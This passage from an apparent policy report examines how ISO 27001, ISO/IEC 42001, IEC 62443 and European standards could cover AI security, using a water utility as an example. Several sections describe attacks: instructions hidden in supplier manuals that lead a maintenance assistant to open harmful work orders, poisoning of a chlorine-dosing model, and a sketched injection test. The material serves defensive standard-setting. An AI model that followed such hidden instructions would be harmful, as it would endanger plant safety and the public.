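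SC 27 is preparing similar guidance on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* describes a draft that covers membership inference, training data extraction, model inversion and insider risk. Its advice includes limiting access, removing or disguising people's identities, and filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Work began in February 2023, and ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091* (2026) shows that in July 2026 the final text reached formal approval, the last step before publication. The guidance would be of little use to the water utility, since chlorine readings are not personal data, but it would be useful to a hospital that trains models on patients' records.

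### New controls in Annex A

Every organisation with an ISO 27001 certificate would have to consider an AI security control in Annex A, even if it had never heard of ISO/IEC 27090. The utility runs two AI systems, so it could hardly exclude the control as irrelevant.

Much would depend on the wording of any new control. Annex A states each control in a single sentence, and the explanation in ISO/IEC 27002 is only guidance. If a new control required organisations to protect AI systems against attacks on their learned behaviour, an auditor could fail a utility that had done nothing, but would find it much harder to fail one that had installed a weak input filter. A more specific control, such as one requiring input filters, would be easier to audit but might be out of date within a few years.

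SC 27 has not extended ISO 27001 itself to AI. It published the current edition in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The edition's only amendment, from February 2024, is a single page on climate action, listed in Standards.ie's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022/Amd 1:2024* (2024). ISO27001security's *ISO27k standards* reports no revision of ISO 27001 in SC 27's work up to November 2026.

ISO/IEC 27002 is slightly further along. ISS's *ISO/IEC PWI 27002* (2026) records a preliminary work item, a stage before formal drafting, from 11 June 2026. SC 27 had already asked its experts whether the current controls had gaps and which new ones they could justify. ISO27001security's *Generic infosec controls* reports that about 4% of some 800 experts responded, with 46 pages of comments. The most popular proposals were for controls on AI governance and security, and on cryptography that can withstand quantum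 computers.

Two of the experts objected that a new control should address a risk, whereas ISO/IEC 27002 does not describe the risks behind its controls. ISO/IEC 27090 could now help with this for AI because it describes attacks and their consequences. The committee will probably discuss another round of comments in March 2027, and ISO27001security expects drafting to take several years after that.

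The same SC 27 member estimates in ISO27001security's *Losing faith in ISO27k* that the new ISO/IEC 27002 will appear in 2029 or 2030. If past experience holds, the committee will settle the technical content in about the first year, then spend the rest of the time on wording and objections from national standards bodies. Editors are likely to reject proposals made after mid-2027, so the standard would be two or three years out of date when it is published.

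Even then, certificates would not change at once. After SC 27 published the latest ISO/IEC 27002 in February 2022, certification continued against the 2013 edition of ISO 27001 and its old Annex A, as SecAware's *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 27001* (2022) explained. The new ISO 27001 followed later that year, and companies had until 31 October 2025 to adopt it, according to BSI's *Transition to the ISO/IEC 27001:2022 standard*. That deadline came three years and eight months after ISO/IEC 27002 was published. At the same pace, an AI control that appears in 2029 or 2030 would apply to every certificate holder by around 2033.

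New, tighter rules may shorten drafting. ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* explains that since 5 October 2026 preliminary work must finish within 24 months. ISO and the IEC then cancel the project if the full standard isn't finished within 36 months of the project's approval, or 48 with an extension. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years, so it would have come close to the extended limit. The deadlines could lead committees to publish less mature standards, or allow a country that opposes a standard to delay it until the project is cancelled.

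A short amendment might be quicker. The climate amendment added text to clauses 4.1 and 4.2, as Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* notes, so organisations now have to consider whether climate change is relevant to their ISMS. A similar amendment for AI would let an auditor fail a company that had never considered whether AI was relevant to its ISMS, but it would do little about a company that had considered this carelessly.

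In *Losing faith in ISO27k*, ISO27001security proposes the more radical change of dropping Annex A and the Statement of Applicability. ISO 27001 would cover only how an organisation directs its security. ISO/IEC 27002 would become a short introduction to specialist standards, each of which a small group could update quickly. This would probably keep the advice on AI more current, but it would remove the one list that every certified organisation must check for forgotten controls.

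### Extra requirements for a sector or technology

ISO once had a procedure for extending ISO 27001 to a particular field. ISO/IEC 27009, in the edition that IEC (2020) describes, allowed committees to add requirements, interpret existing ones more narrowly, and add or modify controls, but not to cancel anything in ISO 27001.

An added requirement is stricter than an added control because organisations cannot exclude requirements. An AI extension might require every organisation that trains models to record its data sources. A company without such a record would fail its audit, whatever its risk assessment concluded.

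ISO and the IEC withdrew ISO/IEC 27009 on 3 May 2023. ISS's *ISO/IEC PWI 27009* (2023) records that they abandoned the preliminary project for a new edition on the same day. Committees therefore no longer have this template, but regulators and certification schemes can still add their own requirements. Germany did so for energy and Japan for cloud services, both using standards that ISO and the IEC had written as guidance.

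ISO/IEC 27019 adapts the controls of ISO/IEC 27002 to energy companies. Germany's federal regulator of energy networks, the Bundesnetzagentur, made it part of certification. The regulator's *Catalogue of IT security requirements*, which draws on both ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 27019, required operators of electricity and gas networks to have a certified ISMS by 31 January 2018. TÜV Saarland's *IT security* explains that the regulator accepts only certification as proof, not an ordinary security audit. An auditor can therefore fail a network operator over controls specific to running a grid.

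The German operators had about two and a half years to comply, counting from August 2015, when TÜV NORD says their duty began. Uptake was certain because the law required it. The scheme later expanded to power generators, and TÜV NORD's *Kundeninfo Energiewirtschaftsgesetz* reports that the law now covers aggregators, companies that provide digital energy services. The Bundesnetzagentur is writing a new catalogue.

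Japan has a voluntary cloud security certification that builds on ISO 27001. It uses the controls in ISO/IEC 27017, which adds cloud controls and advice to ISO/IEC 27002 and grew out of a guideline that Japan's economy ministry issued in 2011. ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 27017 in 2015 as a code of practice, so it could not serve directly as a set of requirements. JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that then ran the country's ISMS accreditation, therefore wrote a separate document, JIP-ISMS517, with requirements for applying the cloud controls. *ISMS クラウドセキュリティ認証の概要* (星, 2016), a seminar paper by the head of JIPDEC's accreditation centre, explains this arrangement. The scheme opened in August 2016. An organisation must hold an ISO 27001 certificate and then pass an audit of the cloud controls for the services it provides or uses (ISMS-AC, *ISMS Cloud Security Certification*).

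A scheme owner could write a similar document for ISO/IEC 27090, but would have more decisions to make. ISO/IEC 27017 lists controls, so JIPDEC could require organisations to apply them where relevant. ISO/IEC 27090 is organised around attacks and gives several possible defences, so someone would have to decide which of them the water utility needs and how well they must work.

ISO may never take this step itself. The second edition of ISO/IEC 27017, which ISO (2026) dates to July 2026, still only "provides guidance", more than ten years after the first. The revision took four years, and the new edition has four controls beyond the 93 in ISO/IEC 27002, two of them on dividing responsibilities between cloud providers and their partners or customers. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27017* says that ISO does not intend to write certifiable requirements for cloud providers.

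Without an official set of requirements, the name on a certificate can mislead. JIPDEC warns that "ISO/IEC 27017 certification" can also refer to certificates outside its own scheme. Certificates that cite ISO/IEC 27090 could cause the same confusion. A customer who sees one should ask which document the auditor used, since ISO/IEC 27090 itself contains no requirements to audit against.

### ISO/IEC 42001, a separate management system

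The 2019 first edition of ISO/IEC 27701 extended ISO 27001 by adding privacy requirements to its information security management system, so auditors could certify companies against it without waiting for a scheme owner to turn guidance into requirements. Japan's accreditation scheme for the standard started in 2020, according to ISMS-AC (2026). The second edition, published in October 2025 according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 27701:2025* (2025), defines a stand-alone privacy management system, so a company can now be certified for privacy without an ISO 27001 certificate.

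In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published a stand-alone standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, without first extending ISO 27001. It defines an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes by which an organisation develops or uses AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that it has the same structure and audit cycle as ISO 27001. The standard also requires an impact assessment where an AI system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society.

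The standard's Annex A has 38 controls under nine objectives. The controls cover AI policies, internal responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. As in ISO 27001, an organisation can exclude a control if it gives a reason.

An auditor could fail the water utility for having no process to record where the dosing model's training data came from. This requirement partly fills a gap that OWASP found in ISO 27001's supplier controls. The auditor could also fail the utility for never considering what would happen to the town if the model recommended too little chlorine. An ISO 27001 risk assessment might miss this problem if a design error caused it, because the assessment covers information security.

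BSI's *ISO/IEC 27001 certified?* divides the issues similarly between the two standards. BSI, a certification body that sells audits to both, assigns confidentiality, integrity and availability to ISO 27001, along with access control, encryption and network separation. It assigns bias, unclear decisions, excessive reliance on automation and harm to the public to ISO/IEC 42001. The website AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* likewise notes that the AI standard has no technical security controls of its own.

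The shared structure makes it practical for the utility to run one programme of internal audits and one management review for both systems, and for an audit team to examine them together. BSI points out that the utility would still need a separate scope statement for its AI systems. It would also receive two certificates. If the auditors found no AI impact assessment, the utility could lose its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but keep its ISO 27001 certificate, and customers who ask only for ISO 27001 would not notice the loss.

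A utility could hold both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 27001 certificates even if nobody had ever tested its assistant against prompt injection. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the utility to assess the assistant's risks but does not specify how well the assistant must resist hidden instructions. Dhiman stresses that the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves others to define what counts as a high or unacceptable risk. ISO 27001 does not mention prompt injection. The European draft standard prEN 18282, by contrast, concerns the security of the AI system itself.

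A real certificate has the same limits. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) became the first major cloud provider to announce ISO/IEC 42001 certification, for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. AWS reports that its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings. The certificate and audit are evidence that AWS follows its own procedures for managing these services. They do not show how often an attack on any of the services would succeed or cover what AWS customers build with them.

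The number of organisations that have followed is hard to establish. Global STD's breakdown of the ISO Survey for 2024 lists 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001, 27701, 27017 or 27019. ISO/IEC 42001 entered the survey only in the next edition. According to the glossary Explore Agentic, the consulting firm BCG said in January 2026 that it was among the first hundred organisations in the world certified to ISO/IEC 42001. If so, fewer than a hundred were certified before BCG, compared with nearly 100,000 ISO 27001 certificates. Uptake may have been limited partly because auditing came later than the standard. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for the bodies that certify AI management systems, only in July 2025, and Japan's accreditation scheme also dates from 2025.

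An organisation can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without having one for ISO 27001. A young AI company might choose only ISO/IEC 42001 because its customers ask about AI. An auditor would then have checked its AI policy and impact assessments, but not necessarily who can copy its model weights or whether former employees can still log in.

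## How IEC 62443 could be extended to AI in industrial plants

No part of IEC 62443 is specifically about AI, and no such part seems to be in development. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) lists eleven parts that the IEC was drafting or revising in May 2026, and no title mentions AI. Belliardi is secretary of TC 65, the IEC committee for industrial automation, but presents his opinions as his own. ISA99, the ISA committee that works on most of the series with the IEC, does not appear to have an AI project either. The IEC could still add AI clauses to existing parts, since the list includes new editions of Parts 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2, which product and process certificates depend on.

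TC 65 has two groups working on AI outside the IEC 62443 series. An ad hoc group coordinates the committee's work on AI in automation, and a newly formed working group is writing IEC 63718, a series on industrial agents, which are programs that act autonomously in a plant. *AI robots in industrial automation* (Naden, 2026), an article for the IEC's magazine, presents IEC 62443 as the leading standard for plant security, to be combined with ISO/IEC 27090. Because ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, adding it gives certifiers no new grounds for failing a product.

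Work on AI is further along in functional safety than in security. Functional safety covers equipment that must respond correctly to prevent injuries. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) is a technical report on the subject, and a series that sets requirements, ISO/IEC 22440, is in preparation. Belliardi considers security standards for factories that rely heavily on AI both more urgent and less developed than the safety standards.

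### What ISA and nine government agencies advise

In *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* (November 2025), ISA calls for comprehensive standards and better training, and asks industry, policymakers and universities to help. It describes AI as an immature technology with "no well-established assurance regime". The new attacks it lists include data poisoning, prompt injection, goal hijacking (diverting an AI system to the attacker's purpose) and excessive agency (a system with more freedom to act than its job requires).

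The paper then recommends starting with IEC 62443 but proposes no new clauses, so both sides of the debate can cite it. According to ISAGCA's summary, *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI*, the paper presents the series as a comprehensive foundation for securing plants that use AI. But ISA would have less reason to call for more standards if the series already covered the new attacks. ISA is also the main developer of the series, so it is unsurprising that it recommends starting there.

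A month later, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published more concrete advice. Several companies that sell security products contributed. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and covers system architecture, human oversight and what to do when the AI fails.

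The agencies prefer that a plant push data out to the AI system rather than give it a standing connection into the control network. They recommend one-way transfer for data that has to reach the business network. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that needs an internet connection, so buyers should ask whether a product can run on site and should be able to switch off its AI features.

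They want a person involved before AI takes critical actions. They urge particular caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from the identities of users and other machines.

The operator should set thresholds at which the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual control. Staff also need to keep the skills to run the plant by hand, which they may lose if they rely on AI for years. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant.

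They also observe that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, so a plant owner who wants to turn this advice into a contract or a certificate has no industrial AI standard to cite.

### Where AI could enter the series

The IEC recently dealt with a similar problem, because much of IEC 62443 predates the industrial internet of things (plant devices that communicate over the internet). Part 1-6, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), recommends how to apply the existing series to these devices and to functions that run in the cloud. It covers risk assessment, target security levels, zone boundaries and all seven foundational requirements. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that the IEC withdraws automatically after four years.

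Part 1-6 adds no requirements, so it did not change any certificate. It is also meant to identify gaps for later revisions to fill. A similar document on AI would probably be the quickest addition to the series, and would give the committees time to see which defences work before making any compulsory. Any AI requirements would have to go into the other parts.

An AI extension to Part 3-2, which covers risk assessment, would require a plant to list each model, its training data and its outputs among the assets in a zone, and to consider AI-specific attacks on them. ISAGCA's *ISA/IEC 62443 and Risk Assessment* already advises plants to list AI risks. The extension would change assessments of operating plants, such as those under the ISASecure scheme that started in 2026. It would not change product certificates, because a supplier cannot assess the risks of a plant it has never seen. Belliardi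 does not list Part 3-2 among the parts under revision.

An extended Part 3-3, which sets system requirements, could require a control system to limit any value it receives from a model, record the model's actions under a separate identity, and switch to conventional control when the model fails. It could also require the system to compare the model's output with a second calculation. Belliardi suggests this kind of "voting", where one voter could be a digital twin, a running simulation of the plant. These requirements would change the system certificate, the rarest of the product certificates.

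An extended Part 4-1, which covers the development process, would require suppliers to include poisoning and prompt injection in their threat models, record where training data and downloaded models came from, and run a fixed set of tests on every retrained version of a model. It could also require them to warn customers when they learn that a model may give bad advice. CISA and its partners ask vendors for such warnings in addition to the usual reports of software vulnerabilities. These changes would affect development-process certificates and, indirectly, component certificates, since assessors examine the supplier's process before they test a component. A European amendment to Part 4-1 is already in draft, published in March as BSI's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026).

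**Part 4-2**, which covers component requirements, could specify how a component containing an AI model must behave under attack. The certificate would then have to name the model version, which is missing from the entries for Eurotech's AI servers. According to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), Parts 4-1 and 4-2 have become the main way device vendors show industrial customers that their products are secure, so new requirements in Part 4-2 would reach the most suppliers.

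A security profile looks like an easier route. A profile selects existing IEC 62443 requirements for a particular industry or product type and explains how each applies. Part 1-5, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2023), sets the rules for writing one. A profile for AI servers could select the relevant requirements of Part 4-2 and specify, for example, that the requirement on authorisation covers the account an assistant uses to open work orders. It could also set a minimum security level. Certificates that cite the same profile would be easier to compare.

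But Part 1-5 does not allow a profile to add new requirements or modify existing ones. Nothing in the series requires a component to resist instructions hidden in a document, so a profile has no requirement to select for that attack. A profile could make the existing protection around a model more consistent, but it would not address the model's behaviour.

Part 2-2 would be useful for a plant in operation because it covers the plant's security protection scheme, meaning the technical measures, procedures and responsibilities that together protect it. ISA (2025) announced its version in December as a technical report, with methods for assessing and validating such a scheme. An owner could use it to decide which combination of controller limits, staff checks and model tests is enough. Because the report is guidance, it would not change a certificate by itself.

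Scheme owners can also act before the committees do, as ISASecure did for internet-connected devices. It has since added a certificate for high-criticality components. Automation World's *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components* (2026) reports that this certificate helps manufacturers meet US National Security Agency requirements and get their products onto a list for national security systems. An AI certificate could arise the same way if a large buyer asked for one.

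### The water plant in zones

The water utility could divide its plant into four zones. The safety zone contains the chlorine alarm and a sensor that serves only the alarm. The control zone contains the other sensors, the pump controller and the operators' screens. The data zone contains the sensor history, the dosing model and the computer that retrains it. The maintenance zone, on the business network, contains the maintenance assistant, the document store and the work-order system. This fits the usual pattern CISA describes, with predictive models close to the process and language models on business networks.

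The conduits between the zones would then carry very little:

| Connection | What the plant allows through | What an attacker could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Control zone to data zone | Sensor readings, one way | False readings from a tampered sensor |
| Data zone to operator | A recommended dose, shown on a separate screen | A plausible dose that is wrong for that day's water |
| Outside suppliers to maintenance zone | Documents, after a malware scan | An instruction hidden in a manual |
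| Maintenance zone to control and safety zones | No network traffic | A harmful work order that the crew carries out by hand |

The last column shows where the zone model does not help. A firewall can check a message's source and format, but it cannot tell a harmful recommendation from a good one. Two of the four paths also run through people. The operator types the recommended dose into the control system, and the maintenance crew walks from the work-order screen to the chlorine alarm. Neither path appears on a network diagram, so a risk assessment that covers only network connections would miss both.

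An extension that concentrated on suppliers could also miss both of the plant's AI systems. The utility trains the dosing model itself and built the assistant from a model it downloaded. Neither is a finished product that a supplier could have certified to Part 4-2, and Part 4-1 does not apply to the utility because it is not a supplier. Unless the committees also changed Part 3-2 or Part 2-1, which covers the owner's security programme and is under revision, the utility could leave both systems unchanged.

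### Why security levels do not fit a model

The risk assessment has to give each zone a target security level, which sets how capable an attacker the zone must withstand. Setting a level for the file that contains the dosing model is no harder than for other software. A plant that wants level 3 for system integrity can look up the required protections against unauthorised changes, but the standard has no such list for the model's behaviour.

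One reason is that the security levels rise with the attacker's skill and means, while a successful attack on a model may require very little of either. The maintenance assistant might resist an expert's elaborate attack and then follow a one-sentence instruction copied from a website. Conventional attacks also become easier once someone publishes a tool, but the supplier can usually fix the vulnerability with a patch, which is not possible for a model.

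The scale is even harder to apply because the assistant's behaviour is probabilistic. Suppose a hidden instruction works one time in ten and attempts are independent. An attacker who sends 20 documents then has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). A patient but unskilled attacker would probably succeed, even though the assistant would withstand most single attempts by a skilled one. Belliardi also warns that probabilistic behaviour makes risk hard to quantify and that engineers may not be able to reproduce an incident.

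The level would also expire each time the utility retrained the dosing model. Agents cause a further difficulty because the use control requirements assume that the plant knows each user's role, and agents can change roles, as Belliardi points out.

One option is to assign the security level to the model's surroundings and assume that the model itself cannot resist any attacker. The plant would then treat the model like an old controller and add a compensating countermeasure, such as a limit on its output. The other option is to measure how the component behaves under attack.

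### An illustrative component requirement

Suppose a supplier sold the maintenance assistant as a finished product. A requirement for it in Part 4-2 might look like the following, which is an illustration and does not come from any standard or draft:

> *Requirement.* An application that uses a language model to read documents from outside its zone, and that can start actions, shall not start a prohibited action in response to an instruction in one of those documents. *Test.* The supplier lists the prohibited actions, such as opening a work order to disconnect an alarm. The tester writes 300 documents of the kind the application normally reads and hides in each an instruction to start one of these actions, using at least ten techniques across the set. The supplier does not see the documents beforehand. The tester runs each document once on the exact version to be certified. The application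 passes if it starts no prohibited action.

The test uses 300 documents because an application with a true attack success rate of 1% would get through 300 independent attempts without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A pass is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1% for attacks like those in the test. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 documents. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because documents that use the same technique are not fully independent and a real attacker repeats whichever technique works best.

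The requirement concerns the action, so a supplier does not have to make the model immune to hidden instructions. It could program the application so that no work order from the assistant can mention an alarm. The application would then pass even if the model followed the hidden instructions in all 300 documents. If that block were in a separate work-order system, it would count towards a system certificate under Part 3-3, but the component alone would fail.

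A committee could define security levels for AI by giving the tester more resources at each level. Published attacks might be enough for level 1. At level 2 the tester would get several days to adapt attacks to the product, and at level 3 a copy of the model's weights. The levels would then correspond to the attacker's strength again, but only for attacks known on the day of the test, because a level 1 attacker can copy a level 3 attack once someone publishes it.

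### Conflicts with plant practice

Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, while a supplier may replace an AI model after months. CISA points out that many plants have older equipment without standard data formats or much computing power, so owners may have to redesign systems to add AI securely. If Part 3-3 required every controller to check values from a model, some old controllers could not do it. The plant would have to add a separate device to check the values or replace a working controller to use an optional AI system.

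Updates are a harder problem, because Part 4-2 certificates name particular versions and the dosing model changes every month. If every new version needed a new certificate, the utility would probably retrain the model less often, and its recommendations could get worse as the river water changed. If retraining didn't require a new certificate, the existing one would soon be out of date.

A compromise would be to certify the retraining process and a fixed set of acceptance tests. The utility would run the tests away from the live plant each month and keep the previous model in case the new one failed. ISAGCA's *AI and Machine Learning in Automation*, a guest post on the alliance's blog, recommends being able to return to an earlier model. Returning to it would not help if it had learned from the same poisoned records. Certifying the retraining process would also make the certificate more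 like one for a development process than one for a product.

Cloud-hosted models make it harder for the plant to control what it runs. The utility's assistant runs on a downloaded model, which stays the same until staff replace it, whereas a cloud provider could change a hosted model without anyone at the plant doing anything. The cloud connection also opens a path through the zone boundary, and the plant loses the function if it fails. In its position paper on cloud computing, ISA says that strict needs for availability and fast response can limit the use of the cloud in real-time control, even as AI increases demand for cloud computing. An extension could require a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, but the plant would have to get both into its contract with the provider.

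A rule separating safety functions from AI ought to be the easiest to write. At the water plant, the chlorine alarm would use its own sensor and a fixed threshold, and an auditor could check that it still works with both AI systems switched off. A general ban on AI in safety functions would be more controversial. CISA's document itself mentions that some modern controllers run small predictive models for tasks including keeping equipment in a known safe state. The coming ISO/IEC 22440 series will also set requirements for AI and functional safety, so a ban in IEC 62443 could soon conflict with another standard from the same organisation. A narrower rule, that no safety function may depend on a language model, would match the agencies' advice.

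### Is containment enough?

Some engineers would say that most of these additions are unnecessary, because IEC 62443 already provides ways to contain an untrusted model. The ISAGCA guest post recommends separating AI systems from critical control networks where possible, so that a break-in does not spread. Much of the agencies' advice on architecture also needs no new requirement, because SR 5.2 already covers network traffic and SR 2.1 covers the assistant's permissions.

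Unlike testing the model, containment does not require knowing the attack in advance, and it still works after the model is retrained. Existing laboratories can check a firewall rule or an account's permissions and give a clear pass or fail. Containment would also have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

Its weakness is that a model is useful only if its output reaches someone or something. Suppose the pump controller accepts any dose between 1 and 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. On a day when cloudy water needs 3, a poisoned model recommends 1.5. The dose is within the limits, the traffic is permitted, and the operator usually accepts the model's recommendations. A higher minimum would stop the attack but waste chlorine on clear days, and the plant uses the model partly to save chlorine. A better safeguard, and one that is ordinary process engineering, would be an independent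 measurement of the chlorine left in the treated water.

Containment probably provides most of the protection needed for models that only give advice, but the current text leaves too much of the containment to the plant. Part 3-3 does not specifically require a limit on a model's output, a fallback when the model fails, or a safety function that works without the model. These requirements would be the most useful first additions to the standard, because they follow established engineering practice and an auditor can check them without understanding machine learning.

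The case for requirements on the model itself gets stronger as plants let AI act. If the utility let the dosing model set the pumps directly, the operator would no longer see each dose before it took effect. If it also let the assistant schedule repairs and order parts, an attacker could do more harm without breaking any access rule. IEC 63718 suggests that TC 65 expects plants to use such agents, but no part of IEC 62443 yet specifies how well an agent must resist manipulation before a plant gives it control.

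## Separate AI security standards and the European law behind them

ISO and the IEC will probably not add an AI control to ISO 27001 before 2029, and IEC 62443 appears to have no AI part in development. European standards bodies have instead started writing separate standards for AI security requirements. A committee can revise these without reopening ISO 27001, on which nearly 100,000 certificates depend.

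Two of these standards matter most. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, published EN 304 223 in December 2025, but no law gives that standard special status. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, are drafting prEN 18282 to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. If the EU accepts prEN 18282, companies will be able to use it to show that they comply with the Act.

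### EN 304 223

EN 304 223 began as a voluntary code of practice from the British government. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and put it to the national standards bodies that autumn. In Britain, the AI Standards Hub hosted an online consultation for industry in November. The national bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard.

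ETSI's standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) groups 13 principles into five phases of an AI system's life. The principles contain 72 provisions, of which 49 include at least one "shall" and 23 include only "should".

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Staff awareness, design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
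| Secure development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | Communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

ETSI assigns duties by role. The water utility would be a developer because it trains the dosing model, a system operator because it runs both AI systems, and a data custodian because it controls the sensor history. It would therefore have duties for both systems, but an extended IEC 62443-4-1 would not cover either system.

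An auditor could easily fail the utility on some of the 49 provisions. For example, ETSI requires developers and system operators to repeat evaluations of any released model they plan to use. If the utility downloaded its language model and has no evaluation records, it does not comply. But the provision does not specify which evaluations to run or what score is good enough, so a utility that checked only how well the model summarises pump manuals could probably pass.

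A broader provision requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which includes evasion and instructions hidden in a document. If the provision were read literally, no assistant built on a language model could comply, because no available technique completely prevents prompt injection. An auditor would almost certainly accept a reasonable effort rather than fail every such assistant.

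Under the provision on threats, developers and operators "shall analyse threats", but covering AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning in threat modelling is only a recommendation ("should"). An auditor could fail the utility for having no threat analysis, which is already possible under ISO 27001, but could not fail it for leaving out data poisoning on the basis of this recommendation alone.

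Elsewhere, too, the ETSI standard requires developers to test a model before release but only recommends using independent testers with AI skills. Operators must keep logs but need not analyse them for signs of poisoning. The standard also only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests, so the utility could retrain its dosing model every month without repeating them.

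EN 304 223 fills some of the gaps that OWASP found in ISO/IEC 27002. A developer that lets outside customers query its model must protect the model against attacks made through those queries, and ETSI gives rate limiting as an example. Developers must record where they obtained public training data. They must also tell operators about AI security threats they cannot resolve, and operators must pass this information on to users. An auditor can check all of this from documents and settings without being an expert in machine learning.

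ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the introduction to EN 304 223, but no provision names it. The most useful protection for the maintenance assistant is a general rule that an AI system may have only the permissions it needs. Operators choose their controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", much as they do under ISO 27001. A certificate to EN 304 223 would therefore be closer to a management-system certificate than to proof that a particular model resists attack. However, ETSI has a companion specification on assessing conformity, TS 104 216.

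### prEN 18282

prEN 18282 takes its structure from one sentence of the AI Act. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five kinds of problem: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

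The draft that CEN and CENELEC put out for comment in May 2026, prEN 18282, makes this sentence into a procedure. If the utility applied it to the dosing model, the work might go as follows:

1. Circumstances. The utility records what the model is for, where it runs and which assets need protection, including the weights and the sensor history.
2. Vulnerabilities. Staff note that the model learns from every record in the history, so a false record can change its recommendations.
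3. Threats. They identify who could exploit this, such as the contractor with permission to edit the database.
4. Risks. They judge how likely and how harmful the attack would be and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
5. Measures. They choose defences, test them and document the results.

Each of the five problems has its own set of measures. The utility might prevent data poisoning by letting only two named engineers edit old records, and detect it by comparing those records with laboratory samples. It could respond to a suspicious change by stopping the next retraining, and resolve the problem by restoring clean records and retraining the model. A fixed minimum dose in the pump controller would be a "control". The draft uses that word more narrowly than ISO 27001 does, to mean a measure that limits the consequences of an attack.

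This procedure makes an attack much harder to overlook than ISO 27001 does. Staff who had never heard of data poisoning would find a heading for it, and the draft includes a binding annex on AI-specific assets. The draft would help them less with the maintenance assistant. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but it covers all threats to generative AI in one clause of about a page, without the five-part scheme. The drafters followed the list in Article 15(5), which does not mention prompt injection.

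prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity measures, such as passwords, patches and network separation, to other standards, though it acknowledges that they still matter. An annex recommends including AI in the organisation's ISMS. This avoids duplicating rules, but a provider could follow every clause of prEN 18282 and still lose its model weights to someone with a stolen administrator password. Following the standard also would not have closed the network connection behind Anthropic's test incidents.

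The rule on alternative measures could matter more than any single requirement. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider can use something else as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible because defences against evasion and prompt injection are immature, and a rigid requirement might be impossible to meet. IEC 62443 similarly accepts compensating countermeasures for old equipment. But an assessor would find it much harder to reject a poor justification than to fail a provider that wrote none. When a provider assesses itself, nobody outside the company has to read the justification before the system goes into use.

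### The enquiry and what follows it

National standards bodies comment and vote on a European draft during the enquiry stage. The enquiry for prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists 6 July as the closing date in Serbia but gives no result. iTeh Standards listed a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. The standard was still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a continually updated briefing on the law's timetable.

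The result of the enquiry matters more than usual because of emergency rules that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025. Normally, a committee revises a draft in response to comments, and the national bodies then vote formally on the final text. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a positive enquiry now allows a standard supporting the AI Act to skip the formal vote. The committee would then leave the comments for the next version. If a national body had objected that a page on generative AI was too little, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the standard with that page unchanged.

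The two organisations also asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said the wider working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports a further decision to postpone new proposals unconnected with the AI Act until the committee has dealt with the enquiry comments. Openness remains a concern, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had raised it with the European Commission, the EU's executive.

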